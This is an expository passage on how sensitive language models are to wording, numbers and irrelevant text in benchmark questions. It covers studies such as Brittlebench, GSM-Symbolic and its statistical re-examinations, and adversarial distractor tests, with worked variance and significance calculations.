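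The reason version 3 was so hard is less clear. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the versions as differing only in their numbers, but versions 2 and 3 also mention the sisters first. Either the order or the numbers could matter, and four versions are too few to separate their effects. All four are also variants of one question, so they show that such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

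Control questions about similar families rule out some simpler explanations for the failures. For example, "How many girls are there in total?" also has the answer M + 1, and models that failed the original problem did well on it. They could evidently parse the numbers and count Alice as a girl. The difficulty seems to come from working out the family relationships from the brother's point of view.

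The researchers published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out the following month and solved nearly all four versions, even with Alice's name changed to Bob. But it did badly on a similar problem that was not yet public, in which Alice and Bob are siblings and the model has to combine facts about both. Llama 3.1-8B showed the same pattern after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of the original problem. A leak of the problem into Claude's training data could therefore explain its result, though the experiment cannot show that one occurred.

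To reduce the risk of leaks, the researchers tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on newer versions of the question. One version replaces the siblings with friends. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 but averaged 58.8% on the friends problem, with large differences between versions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning examples from the DeepSeek-R1 project scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did much better, averaging above 70% over three newer problems. But on a harder problem about circles of colleagues, o1-preview scored below 60% on one version and above 80% on another that differed in only one number. The newest model on the main list is o3-mini, from January 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

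### Brittlebench

The Alice study used many runs of a few versions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) covers far more questions and edits, but with only one run of each. The researchers edited questions from existing benchmarks in four ways. They altered words, for instance by adding typos or splitting words in two. They padded the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or new lines. They also added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question.

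To separate hard questions from sensitivity to wording, they use the same identity that Wang used for data noise and prediction noise. Let Y_ij be 1 if the model gets version j of item i right, and 0 if it does not. Then

Var(Y) = Var_i(E_j[Y_ij]) + E_i[Var_j(Y_ij)].

The first term is large when the model gets some items right in every version and others wrong in every version. The second is large when whether the model gets an item right depends on the version. A model's brittleness score is the second term summed over benchmarks, divided by the total summed over benchmarks.

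Suppose that of 100 items, a model gets 60 right in every version, 20 wrong in every version and the other 20 right in half of the versions. Its average accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the last 20 items contribute to the second term, which is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The brittleness score is 0.05/0.21, or 24%.

In most of the open-weight models, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the share was above 25%. These are upper limits. If the model had a 50% chance of getting each of those 20 items right whatever the wording, a single run per version would give the same score of 24%. With several runs per version, the second term would split again:

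E_i[Var_j(Y_ij)] = E_i[Var_j(p_ij)] + E_i,j[p_ij(1 − p_ij)],

where p_ij is the model's chance of getting that version right. Only the first part is sensitivity to wording, while the rest is prediction noise. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, so its share probably contains little of this noise.

The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the eight models. Romanou and colleagues took the most damaging edit of each type on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, then averaged the losses across the benchmarks.

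| Model | Altered words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, matches the result for Llama 3.1-8B with padding, which added only five meaningless characters to each end of the prompt. This was the largest loss for the worst-affected model. Averaged over the four types of edit, the loss was 11.5 points for Llama 3.1-8B, 5.1 for GPT-5 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Taking the most damaging edit from each group also exaggerates the losses a little, for the same reason that the best of 20 noisy scores is too high.

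The losses from altered words should also be interpreted with care. By default, every word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, which is much worse than most people's typing. GPT-5, used as a judge, flagged only 5 of 2,400 edited questions as having lost anything essential, and people who checked a smaller sample largely agreed. This shows that the questions were still answerable, but they may have been harder to read, and people might also do worse on a question with half its words misspelt.

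GPT-5's results come from its minimal reasoning setting, so they may understate how well it handles these edits when it reasons at length. When researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the three most damaging word edits, step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy but reduced the average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

In Brittlebench, typos hurt most models and paraphrases hardly at all, which seems to contradict Otmakhova and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the edits, since Otmakhova and colleagues changed as little as possible, while Brittlebench corrupted half the words. The measures also differ. If a paraphrase on a 100-item test turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy does not change, but U is 10. A small average loss from paraphrasing can therefore hide many changed answers.

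A single edit also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This counts any change, even two neighbours swapping places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. For the mildest edits, the average correlation was about 0.9, so the order typically changed only slightly. For padding with quotation marks or new lines, it was around 0.65, about the same as if the top model fell to fourth place. Models with close scores will often swap places by chance, so the 63% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of rankings that change on a fresh sample of unedited questions.

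Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suggest that models have become similarly competent on these benchmarks, so they now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. For the weaker models on GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation, because all of a guessing model's variance would be attributed to wording.

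### How much does a harmless edit change?

Researchers often look for bias by making a small edit, such as changing a patient's gender, and counting how often the model's diagnosis changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 on 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they changed the gender, and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. The 14.9% figure on its own is therefore weak evidence of gender bias.

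The difference is only about seven patients. If the two kinds of change were independent, it would have a standard error of 1.6 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect of gender to an extra 4 points. They do not support attributing the whole 14.9% to gender, because swapping "he" for "she" changes the text as well as the patient's gender, and any change to the text may alter the answer.

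Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing the edit of interest against a harmless one:

1. Make the targeted edit to every item and note what share of the tokens (words or pieces of words) it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase each original, changing about the same share of tokens but not the meaning.
3. Run the model under test on the original, the targeted edit and the paraphrase, and record the probability it gives to each possible answer.
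4. For each item, measure how far the targeted edit moved those probabilities from the original, and subtract how far the paraphrase moved them.
5. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero, with a stricter threshold if there are many tests.

Matching the amount of changed text matters because paraphrases that alter more of a question change more answers. When the researchers raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%.

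For the fourth step, they recommend the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the answer probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same but the divergence is about 0.02, so this measure picks up changes that a count of changed answers would miss. It needs access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide. For simple counts, the researchers instead resample the items 1,000 times and check how often the targeted edit fails to change more answers than the paraphrase.

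The researchers applied the test to MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. MedPerturb covers 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about treatment. The researchers ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, five measures and two Llama models. Within each group of 12 tests, they divided the 5% significance threshold by 12. Only five results were significant, and all five came from adding colourful language, such as exclamations, when testing the smaller model. Changing or removing the patient's gender had no significant effect.

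Repeated runs of the unedited prompt would not have been a sufficient control. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had an effect larger than prediction noise, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

The test can detect a large effect. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the answer changed 87% of the time for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. But the test may miss smaller effects. If a paraphrase changed 10% of answers and a gender swap changed 20%, a test on the counts would miss the difference about three times in four, assuming 100 patients, independent changes and this threshold. The divergence is more sensitive, but the null results still do not show that gender has no effect. A paraphrase that accidentally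 changes the meaning also makes a gender effect harder to detect.

Counting how many answers change ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose a paraphrase changes 14 answers in 100, seven from "treat" to "don't treat" and seven the other way, while making the patient female changes 14 answers, all from "treat" to "don't treat". The counts are equal, but only the second edit systematically disadvantages female patients.

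Yang and colleagues address this in another experiment by estimating the direction of the change. They asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female reduced the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, a small but highly significant shift. That would lower a probability of 50% to about 38%, but the model's probabilities were usually far enough from 50% that its answer stayed the same. An evaluator who suspects a bias in a particular direction should test for a shift in that direction.

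### Does robustness come with skill?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that brittleness mostly disappears once a model masters a task, so researchers may not need to spend so much effort measuring it separately. They ran nine open models on 100 items from each of six data sets, with 24 versions of each item that differed in wording, worked examples, temperature and added noise. They counted an item as robust only if the model gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across combinations of model and data set.

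Much of that correlation would arise in almost any model. If a model always answers a share k of four-option questions correctly and guesses anew each time on the rest, as the correction for guessing assumes, its share of robust items is almost exactly k. Accuracy and robustness would then rise together in a straight line. The researchers compare their results with a baseline in which every item has the same chance of success, so a model with 96% accuracy gives 24 right answers in a row only 38% of the time. Real models easily beat this baseline, but so would any model whose chance of success varies between items.

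The correlation also combines very easy data sets with very hard ones, so it is less useful for comparing two models with similar scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the larger and smaller versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss differed in accuracy by one point, but 78% of items were robust for the larger and only 56% for the smaller. With 100 items, the 22-point gap in robustness is more than three standard errors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report this case and consider such differences modest beside the overall trend, but for someone choosing between those two models, the difference matters more than the trend.

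Brittlebench offers some direct evidence against the claim. GPT-5 had high accuracy on the original questions but lost an average of 5.1 points on the edited versions, more than Qwen3-32B (3.6) or Llama 3.3-70B (4.2). This is a weak counterexample because GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, the other leading commercial model, had the smallest average loss of all the models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models.

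The two papers also measure different things. Take the model from the earlier example and suppose that a better one replaces it:

| | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Items right in every version | 60 | 90 |
| Items with the same wrong answer in every version | 20 | 0 |
| Items right in half of the versions | 20 | 10 |
| Average accuracy | 70% | 95% |
| Robust items | 80% | 90% |
| Brittleness score | 24% | 53% |

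Half as many answers now depend on the wording, so robustness has improved along with accuracy. But the brittleness score has more than doubled, because the model no longer gets any items consistently wrong and the total variance has shrunk. A model that rarely changes its answers can therefore still have a high brittleness score on an easy benchmark.

The evidence suggests that models are usually more consistent on tasks they do well, but a high score does not prove that a model is reliable. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the nine models were 95% to 97% accurate, yet between 6% and 19% of reviews got at least one different answer across the 24 versions.

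Consistency on a single question also predicts correctness better on some tests than on others. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen right answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time. On high-school statistics questions from MMLU, the figure was only 60%, compared with 50% by chance. A model can consistently give the same wrong answer, as GPT-4 did on the third version of the Alice problem.

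## GSM-Symbolic and its re-examinations

Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem changes the answer but not the method, so a model that can apply the method should still solve the problem. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 language models this way and concluded that the models could not genuinely reason. Other researchers have since rechecked the statistics, the numbers and the wording of the questions, and the conclusion has held up less well than some of the measurements.

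### Templates, variants and an extra clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, took 100 problems from GSM8K and turned each into a template with variables for the names and numbers. In one problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a new tube of bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys, and the model must find the number of bouncy balls (62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14). The template gives each number a range, and a program draws new values that meet conditions such as a whole-number answer. The researchers generated 50 variants of each problem and divided them into 50 test sets, each with one variant of all 100 problems. The models saw eight solved examples before each question and worked through the question step by step.

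GSM-Symbolic also includes longer versions of the problems. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The first added clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and the second gives a discount on bills over $10. Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

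The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the models.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
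| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Scores also varied between sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data, and that the models match new problems to solution steps they saw in training instead of reasoning about them.

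### How much variation to expect

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts 2025) argues that the variation between sets is unsurprising. If a model's answers behave like tosses of a biased coin, Phi-3.5-mini's score on 100 questions has an expected standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the observed figure was 3.4. For GPT-4o, the expected figure is 2.2 and the observed figure was 1.9. Among 50 such scores, the highest is typically about 4.5 standard deviations above the lowest, so chance would give Phi-3.5-mini a gap of about 17 points. The actual gap was slightly smaller, probably because every set uses the same 100 templates, so no set can contain more of the hard templates than another.

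Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that a model with real understanding would solve every version of a problem or none, rather than behave like a biased coin. This is a fair point when only the names change. Nearly all the models ran without randomness in their answers, so the spread in scores between sets must come from the edits. That spread is no larger than the standard error formula predicts from the models' error rates, but the errors still matter. When the numbers change too, however, a model can understand every version of a problem and still get some of the arithmetic wrong.

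The same formula predicts more variation on the longer problems, because chance variation is largest when accuracy is 50%. Ivanova and colleagues therefore reject the suggestion that the growing spread indicates pattern-matching. Their explanation correctly predicts that the spread grows, but it doesn't always account for its size. The standard deviation of a score on 100 independent questions cannot exceed 5 points, but Phi-3.5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 points on problems with two added clauses. Either those sets contained fewer than 100 questions or the answers weren't independent.

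### Is the drop larger than chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original questions as exact when they tested whether its drop on the variants was significant. The average of Phi-3.5-mini's 50 scores on the variants has a standard error of only about 0.5 points, so its fall from 88.0 to 82.1 appears to be about 12 standard errors. By this test, the difference was significant for nearly every model.

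But the 88.0 comes from just 100 questions, and adding variants cannot make it more precise. If we allow for chance in both scores, Phi-3.5-mini's drop is about 1.5 standard errors. Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which also allows for chance in both scores, and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), while one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions but dispute the assumptions.

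Fisher's test is too cautious here because it ignores the link between each original question and its variants. Ivanova and colleagues couldn't use that link because they had only total scores. A rough way to account for it is to treat the original questions as a 51st set. Phi-3-medium scored 89.0 on them and averaged 82.5 on the other 50 sets, with a standard deviation of 2.9. Its original score is therefore about 2.3 standard deviations above that average, compared with 1.7 standard errors if the link is ignored. Only the first figure would be significant at the 5% level.

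### Larger numbers

The variants may also be harder than the originals. In the toy problem, the total was 62 and the answer was 14, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original question.

To estimate how much this matters, Ivanova and colleagues gave two models plain additions, such as 147 + 562, and measured how accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. For Phi-3.5-mini, their fitted curve implies about 95% accuracy for two two-digit numbers and 92% for two three-digit numbers. The toy problem takes three calculations, which they treated as additions. The chance of getting all three right is the product of the three separate chances:

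- with the template's ranges, 0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 = 82.1%
- with smaller ranges that include the original values, 0.955 × 0.954 × 0.950 = 86.6%

The 4.5-point difference is close to Phi-3.5-mini's total drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the same calculation gives a difference of only 0.8 points.

This shows that number size could matter, but it is only one template, and the estimate for Phi-3.5-mini is probably too pessimistic. The estimated arithmetic success rate of 82.1% equals the model's overall score on the variants, so if the template were typical, arithmetic errors would account for all of the model's mistakes. Models may also add more reliably inside a worked solution than in isolation. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its answers and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over three calculations, this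 difference would lower accuracy by less than 2 points.

### A baseline for every template

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models on the original questions and the variants. This gave them every individual answer, so they could compare each original with its own 50 variants. They used a mixed-effects model, a regression that here gives each template its own level of difficulty:

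log(odds of a right answer) = a + b × variant + u_t,

where "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term u_t is the random effect of template t. It is positive for an easy template and negative for a hard one, and the regression assumes that these values follow a bell curve around zero. Because u_t absorbs the difficulty that an original shares with its variants, b measures only whether variants are harder than originals.

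The result is easier to read as an odds ratio, e^b, which was 0.23 for Phi-2. If Phi-2 has an 80% chance of solving the original version of a problem, its odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.23 gives odds of 0.92 to 1, or a 48% chance of solving a variant.

Długosz and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in b by resampling whole templates 2,000 times and refitting the regression each time, which accounts for clustering within templates. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants, but only Phi-2 still did after Holm's correction for 20 tests.

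A non-significant result here is weak evidence that a model has no drop. For Phi-3-medium, the odds ratio was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.56, so the data are consistent with either a severe loss or a gain. The average fall across the 20 models was 5.3 points. If every model truly lost 5 points and its scores on different sets had a standard deviation of 3, which is typical of the rerun, each model would have about a 38% chance of a significant result when the originals are treated as a 51st set. We would then expect seven or eight significant results out of 20, so the eight observed do not show that the other 12 models were unaffected.

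### Repeated rows in the original results

The rerun also turned up an apparent clerical error in the original paper. For five base models, Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same average and standard deviation on the variants as for the version trained to follow instructions. Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it, for example, both average 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. Two different models are very unlikely to match that closely over 5,000 questions.

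In the rerun, Gemma-7b fell only 0.3 points, from 48.0% to 47.7%, compared with 24 points in the original paper, the largest drop reported there. Llama3-8b, which had appeared to gain 14 points, lost 8. Długosz and colleagues suggest that different model versions or small differences in the prompts caused the mismatches between the two studies. But repeated rows seem a simpler explanation, because one of the paired models has the largest mismatch on the original questions, on the variants and in the size of the drop.

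Two of Ivanova and colleagues' four significant results, those for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, are therefore unreliable. The results for Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 are more credible because both models' performance also dropped significantly in the rerun.

### How much number size explains

Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the original questions with those in the variants and found clearly larger numbers in the variants. At the cutoff where the two sets differed most, the share of numbers below it was 12 percentage points higher in the originals.

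They measured the load on each question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, which gives 5.1 for the original toy problem. In one variant, the child has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total, and the load rises to 7.4. They then added this measure to the regression. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.74, so the larger numbers in that variant would roughly halve the odds.

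Four of the eight significant drops remained significant when number size was held fixed. Długosz and colleagues say that this correction accounts for the other four, but a drop can lose significance without getting much smaller. The table shows the four models whose drops lost significance. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no drop.

| Model | Odds ratio before correction | Odds ratio after correction |
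|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 |

On the log-odds scale, number size explains about half of Phi-3.5-mini's drop but about a fifth of the drop for each of the two Gemma models. The measure does not account for decimals, fractions or the difficulty of each operation, so it may miss some of the extra arithmetic.

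For a more direct check, Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write short Python programs instead of worked solutions, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's score on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, slightly above its 63.0% on the originals. It could evidently set up the right calculation for many of the variants even when it could not reliably carry it out. In one of the two program formats, none of the eight models had a significant drop from the originals to the variants.

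The other prompt changes are harder to interpret. When the researchers only reworded the solved examples, six of the eight drops stopped being significant. Phi-3.5-mini's drop vanished mainly because its score on the original questions fell from 87% to 73%. Familiar wording may have helped the model recall the original solutions. But the researchers had picked these eight models because their first drops were significant, and picking them this way would make the drops shrink on a second test anyway. Running the other 12 models with the new prompts would have shown how much of the change came from selection.

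### Twenty-one models in the same direction

If each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, at least 21 of 25 would fall only about once in 2,200 tries. The drop therefore seems real, even though most of the individual results are inconclusive.

The results aren't independent, though, because some of the models are versions of one another and all of them answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be easier than most of their variants, every model's score would tend to fall on the variants. Testing another 25 models on the same questions would not rule this out.

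Suppose the chance errors in the models' drops are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two models. If there is no true drop, any number of models from 0 to 25 is equally likely to show a fall, so the chance of 21 or more is 5/26, or 19%. The true correlation is unknown, but even a moderate one makes so many falls much less striking. In Długosz and colleagues' rerun, 19 of 20 models fell, but this adds little evidence because they used the same original questions.

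Because models in the same family are related, Ivanova and colleagues chose the largest recent model from each of seven families. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of each change, gave p = 0.047 for these models and p = 0.078 for the smallest model from each family. Both tests still treat the models as if each had answered its own set of questions, when they all shared the same ones. A better test, which neither team reports, would resample the templates and recalculate the average drop across all the models each time.

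The agreement between models is therefore some evidence that the variants are harder for models than these 100 originals, but it doesn't show why. Larger numbers would affect every model, and so would a leak of GSM8K into common training data. Tests on GSM1k also found drops in the Phi and Mistral families, so a leak may well have contributed.

### Irrelevant or ambiguous?

The irrelevant clause had a far larger effect, which chance and larger numbers in the questions cannot explain. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1%, and Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop from the original questions for all 25 models.

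Pattern-matching does not explain the drop in accuracy very well either. Before asking the question with the added clause, Mirzadeh and colleagues showed some models eight solved versions of the same question without it, so a model that copied similar solutions only had to follow them. Most of the stronger models they tested still did badly, though a few weaker ones improved a lot.

Another possibility is that the models interpreted the clause as relevant. People who mention a detail in a question usually want the listener to use it. One GSM-NoOp problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer compares the full costs, but a reader could reasonably leave out the donated items.

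A 2026 rerun was designed to separate the two explanations. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new one for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, which gave 945 usable items. GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. Across all 945 items, GPT-4o lost almost as much accuracy as in the original study. On the 117 items with clauses labelled irrelevant, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was significant. Since GPT-4o was also in the original study, the use of newer models cannot fully explain the smaller losses.

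A sample of 117 questions can rule out a 30-point drop but not a small one. For example, if a model got four questions wrong only with the clause and two wrong only without it, the drop would be 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of about 2 points to a drop of about 6.

The filter is a more serious problem because it rejected 88% of the items, and a clause that one language model easily recognises as irrelevant is probably also easy for other models to ignore. Some of the rejected clauses did change the problem, such as one that said three of a player's baskets were worth two points instead of three. But the filter also rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, which most people would ignore when asked for the current cost. The filter therefore makes the test easier as well as fairer. Claude Opus also labelled the clauses, keeping 36% of them and agreeing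 only weakly with GPT-5.5 (a kappa of 0.32). The drops were not significant on the clauses it kept either, so the result doesn't depend on one model's labels, though both sets of labels come from language models.

Some evidence also suggests that models misuse plainly irrelevant clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe a question that gives the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate the failure. Yang, Huang and colleagues provide broader evidence in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, where they controlled exactly what was irrelevant and still found that it affected models' reasoning.

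Neither the original study nor the rerun tested whether people also act on the clauses that models act on. If nearly everyone ignores such a clause, the models are making a mistake, but if many people act on it too, the question is ambiguous.

### Which claims hold for which models

Changing the numbers probably lowers the scores of the small open models of 2023 and 2024, by about 5 points on average on these 100 problems. The evidence is strong for Phi-2 and suggestive for several others. Larger numbers account for part of the drop, and how much varies by model.

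The claim does not extend to the strongest models in the original study. With new numbers in the questions, GPT-4o scored 0.1 points lower and o1-mini scored 1.5 points higher. O1-preview scored 3.3 points lower, a drop that chance could explain, and it did no worse on problems with two added clauses. If GPT-4o had mainly recalled the solutions to the original questions, new numbers should have lowered its score by much more than 0.1 points.

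*GSM-SEM* (2026) tests somewhat newer models with a different kind of edit. Its variants of GSM8K change what the problem means, and a filter can be set to different levels of strictness. Without the filter, accuracy fell by 1.1% for Grok 3 (p = 0.17), 1.4% for Llama 4 Maverick (p = 0.01) and 2.8% for GPT-4.1 (p = 0.04). At the strictest setting, all three fell by 12% to 14%. Changing what a problem means can also change its difficulty, so the larger drops are hard to interpret without a check that the stricter variants are no harder for people.

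Mirzadeh and colleagues' broadest claim, that language models cannot genuinely reason, does not follow even where the drops are real. Phi-2 had the clearest drop, and most of it disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic. The claim that irrelevant clauses mislead models has better support, at least for the models of 2024, but the size of the effect depends on which clauses count as irrelevant. Given the rerun, obviously irrelevant clauses are unlikely to have a large effect on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the rerun does not show how these models handle clauses that are more tempting to use.

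## Adding cases chosen to be hard

Changing a question's numbers or wording produces questions much like those a model has already passed. Evaluators can also add hard cases. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that developers need such cases even when a test matches real use, because an average counts every error the same. For a self-driving car, misidentifying a pedestrian is more serious than misidentifying a can on the street. Software engineers instead write a separate test for each situation that worries them.

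Random sampling is also a slow way to find rare cases. If one case in a thousand is of a dangerous type, a random test of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains one, the evaluator sees only a single pass or failure. Deliberately collecting a hundred such cases gives a usable estimate of how the model handles that type. But some ways of collecting them produce sets that are biased against particular models or full of mistakes.

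### Cases written to defeat a shortcut

An evaluator who suspects that a model relies on a shortcut can write items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The set should also include items on which the shortcut gives the right answer, as the HANS dataset does. Otherwise, if the shortcut answers "yes" to every item, a model could pass by always answering "no".

The writer chooses these items based on a theory about the task, without looking at which ones a model fails. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) reports that the makers of contrast sets deliberately kept models out of the process. It also warns of bias towards whichever model helps choose the items. However, the method finds only shortcuts that someone has thought of. A set that tests whether an X-ray classifier relies on chest tubes won't reveal that it also relies on the typeface of a hospital's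 labels.

### Distractors, from SQuAD to cats

A distractor is added text that should not change the answer. Jia and Liang (2017) used a program to add distracting sentences to the paragraphs in SQuAD, a reading test, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. If a question asked who won a tournament in 1998, the distractor might be a sentence about who won a different tournament in 1989. The average F1 score of 16 published models, which here gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75% to 36%. When the program could also add ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four models fell to 7%.

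Those models are now outdated, but later ones had similar trouble. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes large drops in accuracy when GSM-IC (2023) and GSM-Plus (2024) added unnecessary sentences to school maths problems.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, 2025) looked for sentences that would make reasoning models fail on any maths problem. They began with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without long reasoning, had solved. GPT-4o proposed an addition to each problem, V3 tried to solve the altered problem, and a third model judged the answer. They repeated this for up to 20 rounds per problem, and V3 eventually failed on 574 problems, or 35%.

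That percentage means little without a baseline. If V3 had a 2% chance of error on any attempt, it would make at least one error in 20 attempts on about a third of the problems, even if the additions had no effect.

The researchers then gave the 574 edited problems to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, which failed 114 of them. When they checked R1's failures by hand, only 60% of those problems still had their original meaning. R1's answer was wrong on about 80% of that 60%, so about half of the apparent failures were real.

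From these they picked three additions that fit any problem: advice to save at least 20% of your earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They tested all three on 225 sampled problems. The table shows each model's error rate as a multiple of its normal rate. Matching these figures to the additions assumes that the paper numbers the additions in the same order throughout.

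| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | "Around 175?" | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-32B trained on R1's output | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

The main result is that R1's error rate tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%. But the last column counts a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to an error, so the model had three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the chance of an error on a single run and errors occur at random, three additions with no effect would give an error rate of 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%. For the Qwen model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and Rajeev and colleagues report 8.0%.

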